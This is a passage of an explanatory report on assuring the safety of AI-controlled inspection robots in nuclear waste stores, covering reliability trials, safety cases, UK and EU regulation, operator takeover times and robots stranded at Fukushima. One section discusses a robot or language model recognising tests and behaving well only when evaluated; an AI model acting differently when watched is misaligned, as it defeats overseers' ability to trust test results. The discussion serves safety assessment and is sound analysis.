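Limited use reveals unexpected problems but provides little evidence about rare failures. A deployment of 35 days with two missions a day, like the one at JET, gives 70 missions. Even if none had a dangerous failure, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that such failures affect fewer than one mission in 24.

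The developer also has to record test results in enough detail to distinguish different kinds of failure. The monitor in Salako and Muhammad's example can either stop a vehicle needlessly or fail to stop it when it should. A log that records only "four failures in 50,000 decisions" leaves out how many were of each kind. Salako and Muhammad show that even a deliberately cautious assessment of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

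It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a stop was necessary. If the example robot's monitor brakes and no collision with the drum follows, the braking might have prevented one or might have been unnecessary. To check, the developer needs the sensor data from just before the stop, to replay the approach in a simulator without the braking. The result then depends on the simulator's accuracy, even though the data came from the real store.

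### When old results stop counting

All these calculations assume that the trials represent the robot's real work. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs the software will receive in use, and point out that its reliability depends on the environment it runs in. If half the real demands on the guard come from robots turning at the end of an aisle, a guard that fails on every turn could still pass 5,990 trials made up only of straight approaches.

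A change to the software raises the same problem, because the trials tested the old version. Zhao and colleagues extended CBI to cover a new version and a new location. The number of extra trials needed depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table applies their formula to a guard that contains software. The old version has passed 1,495 trials, and before those trials the assessor was 90% sure that it practically never fails.

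| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further trials without failure needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 405 |
| 80% | 3,808 |

The last figure is surprising, because the old version needed only 1,495 trials from the start. The developer had verified the old version and could defend a 90% belief that it practically never fails, whereas the assessor has only an 80% belief that the new version is no worse. If the developer repeats the verification and can defend the same 90% belief for the new version, 1,495 new trials will be enough, so repeating the verification may save more than 2,000 trials.

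A figure of 99% is hard to justify for a neural network. Retraining can change all of its parameters, so a network that gets better at recognising crouching workers might get worse at recognising workers on ladders. The figure is much easier to justify for a change to a line of code that only affects the robot's display, provided the developer can show that nothing else changed.

An update to the navigation software doesn't alter a separate guard made of switches and relays, so the device tested in earlier trials is still the one in use. But the update may send the robot towards drums faster or from new angles, so the developer has to check whether those trials included such approaches.

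### A robot that behaves differently in tests

The formulas also assume that the robot behaves the same way in a trial as it does at work. If a robot could recognise a test and was careful only then, its trials would show nothing about its behaviour in the store. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot is safe and a 10% chance that it behaves well only when tested. Either kind of robot would pass every trial, so the assessor would still be only 90% sure of its safety after a million trials.

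There is some evidence of this problem in language models that work on computers. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may recognise when they are being tested. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously for a robot controlled by such a model, but it does not show that any physical robot has behaved this way. A relay that opens when a whisker bends does not have this problem, because it cannot distinguish a test from real use.

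A network can also do better in tests without recognising that it is being tested. If every training image of a worker came from the mock-up, the network may depend on the mock-up's plain white wall to pick out a person, and do worse when the person is in front of a cluttered rack. The developer can look for both problems by placing a dummy in the real aisle during an ordinary patrol, without changing the robot's instructions, the lighting or the schedule. If the robot misses the dummy more often there than on the test floor, the test-floor results can't support a claim about the store.

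## Making the safety case to a regulator

By now the developer of the example robot may have a list of hazards, a few proofs, a guard and several thousand trial results. None of these alone shows that the robot is acceptably safe in a particular store. In the safety case, the developer has to explain how they fit together and what protects people where the evidence is limited.

The company that holds a British nuclear site's licence has to make the safety case for a robot used there, even if it bought the robot from a supplier. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), suppliers can take on some of the work but not the legal accountability, so the company needs enough expertise to challenge what they tell it. British nuclear safety law mostly sets goals and lets the company choose how to meet them. A new kind of robot can therefore be allowed even if no regulation mentions it, but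 the company can't prove that it is safe by completing a checklist.

### A short safety case for the inspection robot

British nuclear safety cases often use a structure called claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that must be true for the robot to be safe. Evidence is something an assessor can examine, such as a test record. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim.

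The tree below adapts a framework that Adelard drew up in 2023 for a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies discuss how to assure a new technology before anyone applies to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the framework. The evidence in the tree is invented.

- **Main claim: The robot is acceptably safe to patrol this store.** Argument: it is safe if it meets the right requirements, now and for as long as it is in use.
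  - **Claim 1: The requirements cover the hazards of this store.** Evidence: the hazard analysis and an independent review of it.
  - **Claim 2: The robot meets the requirements now.** Argument: it meets each one separately. (Only two appear here.)
    - **Claim 2a: The guard fails to stop the robot before it hits a drum on at most 5 demands in 10,000.** Evidence: 5,990 independent trials without a failure, brake measurements on the store's floor, and an inspection confirming that the guard has its own laser scanner and shares no parts with the navigation system.
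    - **Claim 2b: The robot overlooks a corroded drum at most one time in ten.** Evidence: its neural network found the corrosion in 97 of 100 photographs from another store.
  - **Claim 3: The robot will continue to meet the requirements.** Evidence: a maintenance plan and rules for approving changes.

Claim 2a is well supported. The trials show with 95% confidence that the target is met, and an assessor can check that the guard is independent by tracing its wiring.

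Claim 2b is poorly supported despite good test results. Three misses in 100 would justify 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 8% of corroded drums, but only in photographs like those in the test. The new store may have different lamps, paint and rust, and the safety case gives no reason to expect the same result there. The developer could photograph corroded drums in the new store and repeat the test, or the company could have a person check all the photographs instead of relying on the network.

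Adelard's framework also includes the easily forgotten claim that meeting the requirements would make the system acceptably safe. That claim would have been false for the robot that could stop for stationary objects but not for a worker walking towards it, because the robot met every requirement and could still hit somebody.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In the UK, the company also has to show that it has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble required would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. The company must therefore usually take a precaution even if it costs slightly more than it is expected to save.

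Suppose the example robot will work for 20 years, and its guard allows an average of one breached drum in 2,000 years. The chance of a breach during the robot's life is then about 1%. A second sensor would cut this to 0.1%. If a breach would do £5 million worth of harm, the reduction in risk is worth 0.9% of that, or £45,000. The company clearly has to fit the sensor if it costs £10,000, and probably still does at £60,000, but could reasonably refuse at £2 million. The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, so the company and the regulator might disagree about a sensor that costs £300,000.

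Meeting a SIL target is therefore not enough if another precaution would be cheap. The company must also compare the robot with other ways of doing the job. If a camera on a fixed rail could photograph every drum, the company would need a good reason to use a robot that chooses its own route. If the alternative is to send people in, the radiation dose they would receive counts in the robot's favour. ONR wants these comparisons to cover the whole life of the system, but notes that there is often little real-world data on AI to base them on.

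### Sound production and independent checking

When safety depends on software, ONR's inspectors look for two kinds of support, which their guidance calls production excellence and independent confidence-building. Production excellence means that the developers followed good practice from the specification to the final tests. For independent confidence-building, people who did not write the software examine the finished product, preferably with different tools, and review how the developers tested it.

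A careful team can misunderstand a requirement and then write tests that repeat the misunderstanding. Outsiders are more likely to notice the mistake, but they can't examine everything, so they also need evidence that the team worked carefully. The interceptor in Safe-ROS, which blocks motion commands after a stop request, is small enough that its developers could document the requirement and test each function, and a second team could then analyse the Python program that runs on the robot, rather than the model used for the proof. The second team could also check whether the 5 cm stopping threshold is measured from the lidar or the bumper.

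A neural network makes both jobs harder, because it has no complete specification and checkers can't read it as they would a program. The 2023 sandbox group also expected difficulty getting access to the code. It suggested that many hours of industrial use could count towards production excellence when the company claims only modest reliability. But hours gained in a warehouse would be weak evidence of how the robot would perform in a store full of corroded drums.

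### Advice from the 2023 sandbox

The sandbox group that recommended assuming the AI fails also advised companies to build confidence in it by introducing it in phases. In one suggested sequence, the AI learns from an operator, then works under the operator's supervision, and finally works alone. In the first phase for the inspection robot, a person could drive it while the network marks suspected corrosion. Inspectors could then compare the marks with their own findings, without relying on the network for any decision.

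The group did not think anyone could yet put a number on the reliability of an AI component. It noted that earlier attempts to assign AI a SIL had failed, and thought such numbers could encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, a team told to reach 99% might leave difficult photographs out of the test. The group preferred to judge whether the whole system, including its guards, meets its requirements and fails in ways that people can recognise.

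It also advised companies moving an AI system to a new operation to assume that the existing training data are inadequate unless they can show otherwise. Under this rule, an assessor should reject claim 2b as it stands. The company may also have to repeat some factory tests on site, because lighting and temperature can change how the AI performs.

These recommendations are sensible, but nobody tried them on a working glovebox. The group's other example, AI that looks for defects in structures, raised quite different questions. ONR and the Environment Agency took this as evidence that regulators should set principles for AI rather than detailed rules.

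### "No method exists"

In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a system. If this is right, a developer can't assign a SIL to the example robot's network and include it in the calculation alongside the guard.

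The statement is fair as a description of what a safety case can rely on, but too strong if taken literally. Anyone can count the misses in 100 photographs, and one of the vision studies described earlier calculated a rate of dangerous failures within the SIL 2 limit. But such numbers hold only if future images resemble the test images, and nobody has a general way to calculate how likely that is.

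The three regulators also argue that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of their safety. They suggest relying instead on the design of the whole system. If conventional components limit the AI's outputs to a safe range, the company may not need to know how often the AI is wrong.

How much protection the AI needs depends on how serious a failure would be and how much the AI decides for itself. The regulators are most cautious when a failure could be serious and nobody has time to check the output before it takes effect. The example robot's steering is such a case, because no person can review each command, so it needs a guard or another robust protection. A person can review the photographs behind its corrosion reports the next day, but would have to include some of the drums the network passed as sound, because checking only the alarms would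 never reveal a missed drum.

The paper gives an example of AI increasing the risk indirectly. A power station uses AI to decide which turbine maintenance it can skip. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and place extra demands on its safety systems. Similarly, a robot with poor navigation places extra demands on its guard.

The regulators do not oppose using AI in dangerous places, and suggest that in a glovebox the risk of the AI damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the benefit of a lower dose to operators. But if the assessor assumes that the AI will fail, as the 2023 group recommended, the risk can be negligible only if the failure would do little damage. The regulators' argument is therefore much more convincing for a weak arm in a strong glovebox than for a powerful arm in a 60-year-old one.

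The paper is not formal guidance, and approval in one of the three countries does not bind the other two.

### The sandbox report of April 2026

ONR's second sandbox, described in a report dated April 2026, considered four proposed applications of computer vision, using networks that stop learning before use. Two would look for defects in X-ray images of welds, one would estimate how runny radioactive sludge is, and one would help to sort waste. The group found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation.

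This finding is encouraging for developers, but limited. The group worked from mock safety cases and limited information, and ONR says that whether a real system meets the requirements will depend on its detailed design. In some of the proposals, other steps in the process would partly make up for the AI's mistakes. None of the four is a robot that chooses its own route, so the finding is only weak evidence that one would be acceptable. ONR is less careful in its announcement, where it says the project demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses "can be pursued safely", although the project did not test whether any of them was safe.

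The weld inspection proposal shows that regulators can discuss numerical targets for AI when the task is narrow. Its target is to detect 90% of significant defects, with 95% confidence. By the formula used for the guard, a network could meet this target by finding 29 out of 29 defects. But its developers trained and tested it only on images that contained defects. A network that reported a defect in every image would pass such a test, so the developers also need images of sound welds to measure false alarms.

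The waste sorting proposal is closer to the robots at Oldbury. The present manual process puts no items in the wrong category, while the network detects about 80% of the items it is looking for. A separate gamma detector checks the items that the network identifies, but the 20% that the network misses matter more for safety. If they stay in the expensive route for intermediate-level waste, the company wastes money, but if they go into a cheaper route, radioactive items could end up in the wrong store.

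The report also summarises research that Adelard completed for ONR in 2026. Researchers have not yet found a suitable way to assure the AI itself where a failure would have significant consequences. But ONR sees signs that a well-designed system around the AI may be enough in some applications. It advises companies that are unsure how reliable the AI is to start with strict controls and relax them only when experience shows they are unnecessary.

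### European rules from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* records the correction that set this date.

For six categories of machinery, the manufacturer must have an outside body assess whether the product complies. According to the European Parliament, two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. A requirement quoted by IBF Solutions says the manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover any hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market and could result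 from the way its behaviour is meant to evolve. If the example robot were designed to learn faster routes, its manufacturer would have to consider whether it might learn to cut corners close to the drum racks.

But the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also those that stopped learning after training. Most machine-learning systems in use have stopped learning, so the first reading would exclude them. The table applies the two categories to parts of the example robot.

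| Part of the robot | Must an outside body assess it? |
|---|---|
| Whiskers and a relay that cut the power | No, because nothing in them learns |
| A network that detects people, applies the brakes and keeps learning in the store | Yes |
| The same network, if it stops learning before the robot goes on sale | Unclear |
| A network that looks for corroded drums | Probably not, because it does not protect anyone from the robot |

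The Regulation excludes a robot designed for or used in a nuclear installation only if complying with it could undermine the installation's nuclear safety. This exclusion might apply if a required emergency stop would make the robot's arm drop a container.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the rules for AI in machinery. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, such as good data, technical documentation and human oversight, no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply from 2 August 2028. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, these requirements will also apply directly in Northern Ireland.

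EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, explains that a manufacturer should now need one assessment instead of two. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, published in Social Europe, objects that machinery will have no AI-specific legal requirements until 2028. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record of why.

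Removing machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements is only part of the cause of this gap. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the same law postponed the high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products to the same date. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply, as will the outside assessment of self-evolving safety components. Manufacturers can also voluntarily follow standards written for the AI Act. But the critics are right that a voluntary standard is a poor substitute for a legal duty, especially for a network that stopped learning before sale and may need no outside assessment.

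A robot that complies with the Machinery Regulation would still need a safety case in a British nuclear store. An outside body might confirm that the robot brakes for people, but it would have no reason to check whether the robot's network can recognise rust on the drums in that store.

### The safety case for the Nimrod

A safety case can fail because the people writing it already believe its conclusion. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years.

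*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, approved it without checking it properly.

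In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She considers this a weakness of the safety case method, and thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The same concern applies to some extent to the 2026 sandbox, whose stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI. Its participants had good reason to hope they would find no fundamental obstacle. When the British regulators were planning their 2023 sandbox, the Civil Aviation Authority told them to expect applications to fail, because many did in its own sandboxes. ONR does have a safeguard, since a separate team will decide on any real application.

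### Searching for evidence against the case

Supporters of safety cases reply that the method can include the search Leveson wants. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose building confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it, which they call defeaters, and eliminating them one by one. A defeater can challenge the claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. The table applies this method to claim 2a, the better supported of the two.

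| What it challenges | Possible defeater | How to investigate it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The guard may fail to detect a drum wrapped in clear plastic | Drive the robot at wrapped drums |
| The evidence | The technician may have left out trials that went wrong | Compare the results with the robot's own log |
| The step between them | All the trials may have been straight approaches, while some real demands occur on turns | Compare the trial approaches with recorded patrols |

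Suppose the assessor tests the guard with drums wrapped in clear plastic and it misses half of them. If 1% of real demands involve a wrapped drum, the guard will fail on about 50 demands in 10,000, ten times the target. The 5,990 successful trials did not reveal this problem because they used only bare drums. The company could ban clear plastic from the store, or add an ultrasonic sensor to the guard and repeat the trials with both bare and wrapped drums.

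If the assessor can't eliminate a defeater, it should stay in the safety case where the regulator can see it. The company can then explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, or restrict the robot until the defeater is answered. Without this record, a regulator reading claim 2b might see only 97 successes in 100.

A list of defeaters can be incomplete, just like a list of hazards, and people who want the robot approved may choose defeaters that are easy to dismiss. The company should have people search for defeaters who lose nothing if the robot is rejected. QinetiQ was independent on paper, so a regulator should also ask what the checkers tried that could have changed their conclusion.

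## Supervising, updating and recovering the robot in service

Claim 3 in the inspection robot's safety case was that the robot would continue to meet its requirements. At approval, only plans support this claim, because nobody has yet seen how the brakes wear or how the next software version performs. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, each stage of an installation's life needs a valid safety case that includes the operating limits, inspections and tests that safety depends on. The company therefore has to decide in advance who will watch the robot, what will trigger a new assessment, and how to get the robot out if it breaks down.

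### Releasing the robot in stages

Regulators already advise companies to introduce AI in phases. It is harder to decide when to move to the next phase and when to go back. The table gives a possible plan for the example robot, with illustrative thresholds.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to move on | What should reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | A person drives, and the software displays the route and speed it would have chosen | No unsafe suggestion in 299 different situations | An unsafe suggestion restarts the count after a repair |
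| Acts with approval | The robot proposes each stretch of its route and waits for a person to accept it | No unsafe proposal in 299 stretches, and operators reject the faulty ones that testers plant | An unsafe proposal, even if the operator rejects it |
| Acts under watch | The robot drives itself, and an operator can stop it | 299 patrols in which neither the operator nor the guard had to prevent a collision | Either of them has to prevent one |
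| Acts alone | The robot patrols one dry aisle behind a locked door | New evidence for each aisle or condition added | Any contact, a broken assumption, or too many demands on the guard |

A perfect record in the advice stage can be misleading, because a careful driver keeps the robot out of trouble. When it drives itself, the robot might stop too close to a rack and have to manoeuvre out, a situation that may never have come up in the advice stage.

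The approval stage depends on the operator's attention. Suppose one proposal in 200 is unsafe. If the operator rejects nine out of ten of these, the robot makes an unsafe movement once in 2,000 proposals. After weeks of accepting good proposals, the operator may reject only half of the bad ones, and the rate rises to one in 400. The company can use planted faults to measure this decline.

The watched stage takes about five months at two patrols a day. Even if the guard had no collisions to prevent in that time, the company could be 95% confident only that there would be fewer than about seven a year. The guard's target assumed one a year, and supporting that assumption would take about three years of patrols. In the meantime, the company could fit a better guard or keep the robot in an aisle where a breached drum would do less damage.

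Before the release, when nobody yet has a schedule to protect, the company should write the rules for going back. One rule should be to stop the robot working alone if two demands on the guard occur in the same month, even if the guard worked both times. If demands really occur once a year on average, two would occur by chance in only about one month in 300.

### Can a person step in quickly enough?

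An operator who supervises the robot is a safety function, so the company needs evidence that the operator will respond in time. Remote operators may watch camera feeds for long periods or wait for alerts. *Attune* (2026) cites research in which poorly designed screens led to high workload and misdirected attention.

Most measurements of how quickly people take over from automation come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s between studies, with an overall average of 2.72 s. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in non-urgent situations. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to take over, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial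 to safety* (2017), and were slower and less consistent when they had been reading a newspaper.

The table shows how far the example robot would travel before stopping if its operator took as long as these drivers did. The total includes the distance the robot covers during its own 0.2 s delay and while braking.

| Operator's response | Distance at 1 m/s | Distance at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s (fastest of the 26 drivers) | 2.6 m | 0.7 m |
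| 2.72 s (overall average) | 3.4 m | 0.9 m |
| 5 s (assumed) | 5.7 m | 1.6 m |
| 25.7 s (slowest of the 26 drivers) | 26.4 m | 7.8 m |

With a 5 s response, the robot travels 5 m before it receives the command and another 0.7 m before it stops. A worker walking towards it at 2 m/s would cover 12.4 m in that time, so the operator would have to notice the danger while the robot and the worker were still 18.1 m apart.

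These times may underestimate how long a robot's operator would need. Liang and colleagues count from the request to take over until the driver's first deliberate use of the controls, but the operator may get no request and have to notice the problem unaided. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that participants knew they were in an experiment, and that their own analysis measured how soon people took over, not how well. However, the slowest drivers were under no time pressure and might have reacted faster in an emergency.

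Some of the delay is avoidable. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that people took over sooner on average when the alert used sound or vibration and when they were not holding a device. But warning people earlier has limits, because they may treat an early request as a false alarm. A wheeled robot can usually avoid the problem by stopping before it calls the operator, so that a slow answer delays the patrol but doesn't cause a collision.

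The British nuclear guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* (ONR, 2024) likewise says protection should start automatically against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, so that nobody has to act during that time. The figure comes from power reactors, and a company with a simpler facility can argue for a shorter period. But it would struggle to justify relying on a person to prevent a collision that is seconds away. ONR also wants operators to be able to start a protective action but not to cancel a correct one, so the example robot's operator should have a stop button but no button that disables the guard.

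People can also make things worse when they intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel by sending the robot somewhere new. Novices intervened earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. After novices intervened, the area the robot explored was not significantly different from the area it explored alone, and in one tunnel the robot did better without human help.

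The novices were nevertheless as confident as the experts, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8. Only five participants were experienced, and the study measured exploration rather than accidents, so it can't show how well people make emergency stops. It is still a good reason to judge operators by how they handle planted faults rather than by their confidence.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help, but a robot can ask only about problems it detects. In the tunnel where it did better alone, it eventually made the mistake of driving back through a tunnel it had already explored, and few participants noticed that either. An operator who relies on the robot's own cameras may also miss a worker the robot has failed to detect in dust.

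### When the signal is lost

A stop button also needs a working link to the robot. Thick concrete and steel can block radio, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that Quince, a robot used at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, could not receive wireless signals inside the reactor buildings and needed a cable. Losing video alone can halt a mission, as ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample* reports from the same site.

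Suppose the example robot brakes whenever it has received no signal for 1 s. At top speed, it stops within 1.7 m of losing contact. This keeps it from driving on unsupervised, but may leave it where no command can reach it. It could instead reverse slowly to the last place with a signal, provided that its guard also covers the space behind it and nobody has blocked the route. The company would have to include this manoeuvre in the safety case, because an operator could not stop the robot while it had no signal.

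It is better to find gaps in the signal before the first patrol. The company can measure the signal along the whole route, including with the shield doors closed, and confine the watched stage to places where the link works. Asama (2024), in *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi*, recommends combining wired and wireless links and installing wireless equipment inside the buildings.

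### What explanations can add

An operator who finds the robot in an unexpected place needs to know why it went there. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. All its sensor information goes through the rule-based program that makes the decisions, and a second program uses the stored record to answer questions.

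If the operator asks why the rover went to point C instead of point B, the rover could report that it detected an obstacle on the way to B and show the image. From the image, the operator might recognise the "obstacle" as a reflection on the floor, a perception error that a log of positions would not show.

An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a point close to a drum. The program would try the instruction without moving the wheels and report which rule blocked it. This checks a rule quickly, but it tests only the cases the inspector thinks of, and the answer depends on the rover's map being right.

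The design was a proposal, with no working robot to test it. It also can't explain why a neural network failed to detect a worker, because the record would contain no worker. Luckcuck and colleagues warn that too much detail could delay an operator at a critical moment. In an emergency, the robot should stop before giving an explanation.

### Which evidence a change invalidates

Any change to the robot can break an assumption in its safety case. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for developers to check each modification against the original design and verification records, for both the changed part and the whole robot. The table applies this to the example robot.

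| Change | Evidence to replace or recheck | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New navigation software | Tests of the navigation, proofs about the old program, and the expected number of demands on the guard | Trials of a separate guard, if they covered the new speeds and angles of approach |
| A retrained neural network | Its test results, robustness proofs and error ranges | Proofs about the planner's written rules |
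| A new tool on the robot | Stopping distance, contact forces, battery life, and any certificate for explosive atmospheres | Tests of the cameras, if the tool doesn't block their view |
| Worn brakes | Every calculation that uses the original braking figure | Results for detecting people and drums |
| Radiation damage to a camera | Its detection rate and error ranges | Brake tests, and results for sensors that the company has checked separately |

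Abeywickrama and colleagues propose software to track these connections. After a change, it would mark each claim in the safety case as valid, invalid or uncertain, and estimate the cost of renewing the evidence. Monitors on the robot could also reopen a claim when one of its assumptions fails. So far the team has demonstrated only the design stage, in which software rewrites part of the safety argument when the results of a proof change. An assessor still has to check that nobody left out a connection, such as the one between a heavier tool and the brakes.

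Wear needs regular measurement because it changes the robot without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose the safety case allows the example robot a stopping distance of up to 0.8 m, which requires a braking deceleration of at least 0.83 m/s². If the brakes start at 1 m/s² and lose 0.01 m/s² a week, they will reach the limit after about 17 weeks. With only a yearly inspection, the robot could work outside its safety case for 35 weeks. A daily test stop would reveal the decline. The robot should measure each stop by its distance to a fixed wall rather than by counting wheel turns, because locked wheels stop turning while the robot may still be sliding.

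Radiation damage is less predictable. In a test Asama describes, four cameras of the same model failed after absorbing 141, 163, 192 and 224 grays, a unit of radiation dose. A developer who had tested only the toughest camera would have greatly overestimated how long the others would last. If the example robot's cameras absorb 1 gray a week, replacing them after a year would leave a wide margin below the earliest failure. But slow exposure may affect a camera differently from a test lasting minutes, so the company would still need to check the images. After each failure, Asama's system continued to build an overhead view from the remaining cameras, which would give an operator some chance of driving the robot out.

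### Why learning is usually switched off

If a robot kept learning in the store, its network would change after every patrol, and its test results would soon be for an outdated version. Developers therefore usually freeze the network before release. The robot can still collect images, but the developers use them to train a new version elsewhere, which they test and release like any other update.

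The feedback available in the store is also one-sided. The robot's log records a needless stop when it stops for a shadow, but may record nothing when it fails to detect a worker who happens to step aside. A network that learned from this log would be corrected mainly for stopping too often, and could gradually become less likely to stop for people.

Before replacing the old network, developers can run the new one alongside it without connecting it to the motors. People then examine every image on which the two disagree. This can reveal where the new version is worse, but not mistakes that both versions make.

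### Unauthorised commands

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* notes that a security failure can become a safety failure. The robot should accept commands and software only from sources it can verify, and each person should have only the permissions their job requires. For example, an operator who can start a patrol doesn't need permission to change the speed limit. The company should keep a record of every command and be able to restore the last approved software.

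Failure rates from ordinary trials do not apply to an intruder, because one who knew that the guard often misses drums wrapped in clear plastic could choose those drums every time. Limits built into the gears and motors hold even against an intruder who controls all the software.

Stop commands must work quickly in an emergency, but an unauthorised one could strand the robot in a doorway. A wired stop button inside the controlled area could work without a password, while the robot could require proof of identity for stop commands sent over the network.

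### The robots left behind at Fukushima

Several remotely operated robots never came back from the damaged reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. One of them, Quince, had much in common with the example robot. It weighed 26.4 kg and had a top speed of 1.6 m/s. In October 2011, its communications cable snagged during a survey, stranding it on the third floor of the unit 2 reactor building. Later versions had an automatic cable winder.

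In April 2015, a robot got stuck after travelling about 10 m through unit 1, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, abandoned it. A second robot took a different route, according to Defense One's *These Robots Are Stranded Inside a Nuclear Disaster* (2015). Fortune (2016) reported that five robots had failed to return from the reactors by March 2016.

The next year, a scorpion-shaped robot stopped on debris in unit 2, two hours into a planned ten-hour mission. The Guardian's *Dying robots and failing hope* (2017) describes how engineers cut its cable by remote control. Nobody could be sent in. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the robot measured 210 sieverts an hour, enough to deliver a probably fatal dose in about two minutes. TEPCO left the robot where it would not block a future probe, the Southeast Missourian reported.

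Asama attributes such losses to communication failures, operators' mistakes and radiation damage, and mentions the use of prototypes in unknown surroundings. People controlled these robots, so the cases are not evidence about decisions a robot makes on its own. But an autonomous robot can lose its signal or get stuck in the same ways, and may be further from help when it does.

A stranded robot can obstruct other robots and people. Quince was 48 cm wide. A robot of that width leaves a 72 cm gap if it stops against one side of a 1.2 m aisle, but if it stops in the middle, the 36 cm on either side is too narrow for an identical robot to pass. A stranded robot might also prevent a shield door from closing, stop inspectors from reaching a leaking drum, or block an escape route. If it can still move, it should move to one side before it shuts down.

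*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* asks developers to show that people can safely reach the robot or remove it, even if it has failed completely. A tow hook may not be enough, because the spring-loaded brakes that stop the example robot when it loses power also lock its wheels, and a rescue robot with the same weight and tyres may spin its own wheels without moving it. The robot needs a mechanical brake release that a person or another robot can reach, and whoever uses it must first make sure the failed robot can't roll away or restart.

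Sending people in to recover the robot may be reasonable in a store with a low dose rate. At an assumed 0.1 millisieverts an hour, two people spending half an hour on a recovery would receive a combined dose of 0.1 millisieverts. One person inspecting the store for an hour each week would receive 5.2 millisieverts a year, so using the robot would reduce the total dose as long as it needed fewer than 52 recoveries a year. Where nobody can enter, the company should have a tested way to remove the robot in place before the first patrol, or keep the robot out of any place where it would block something important if it got stuck.
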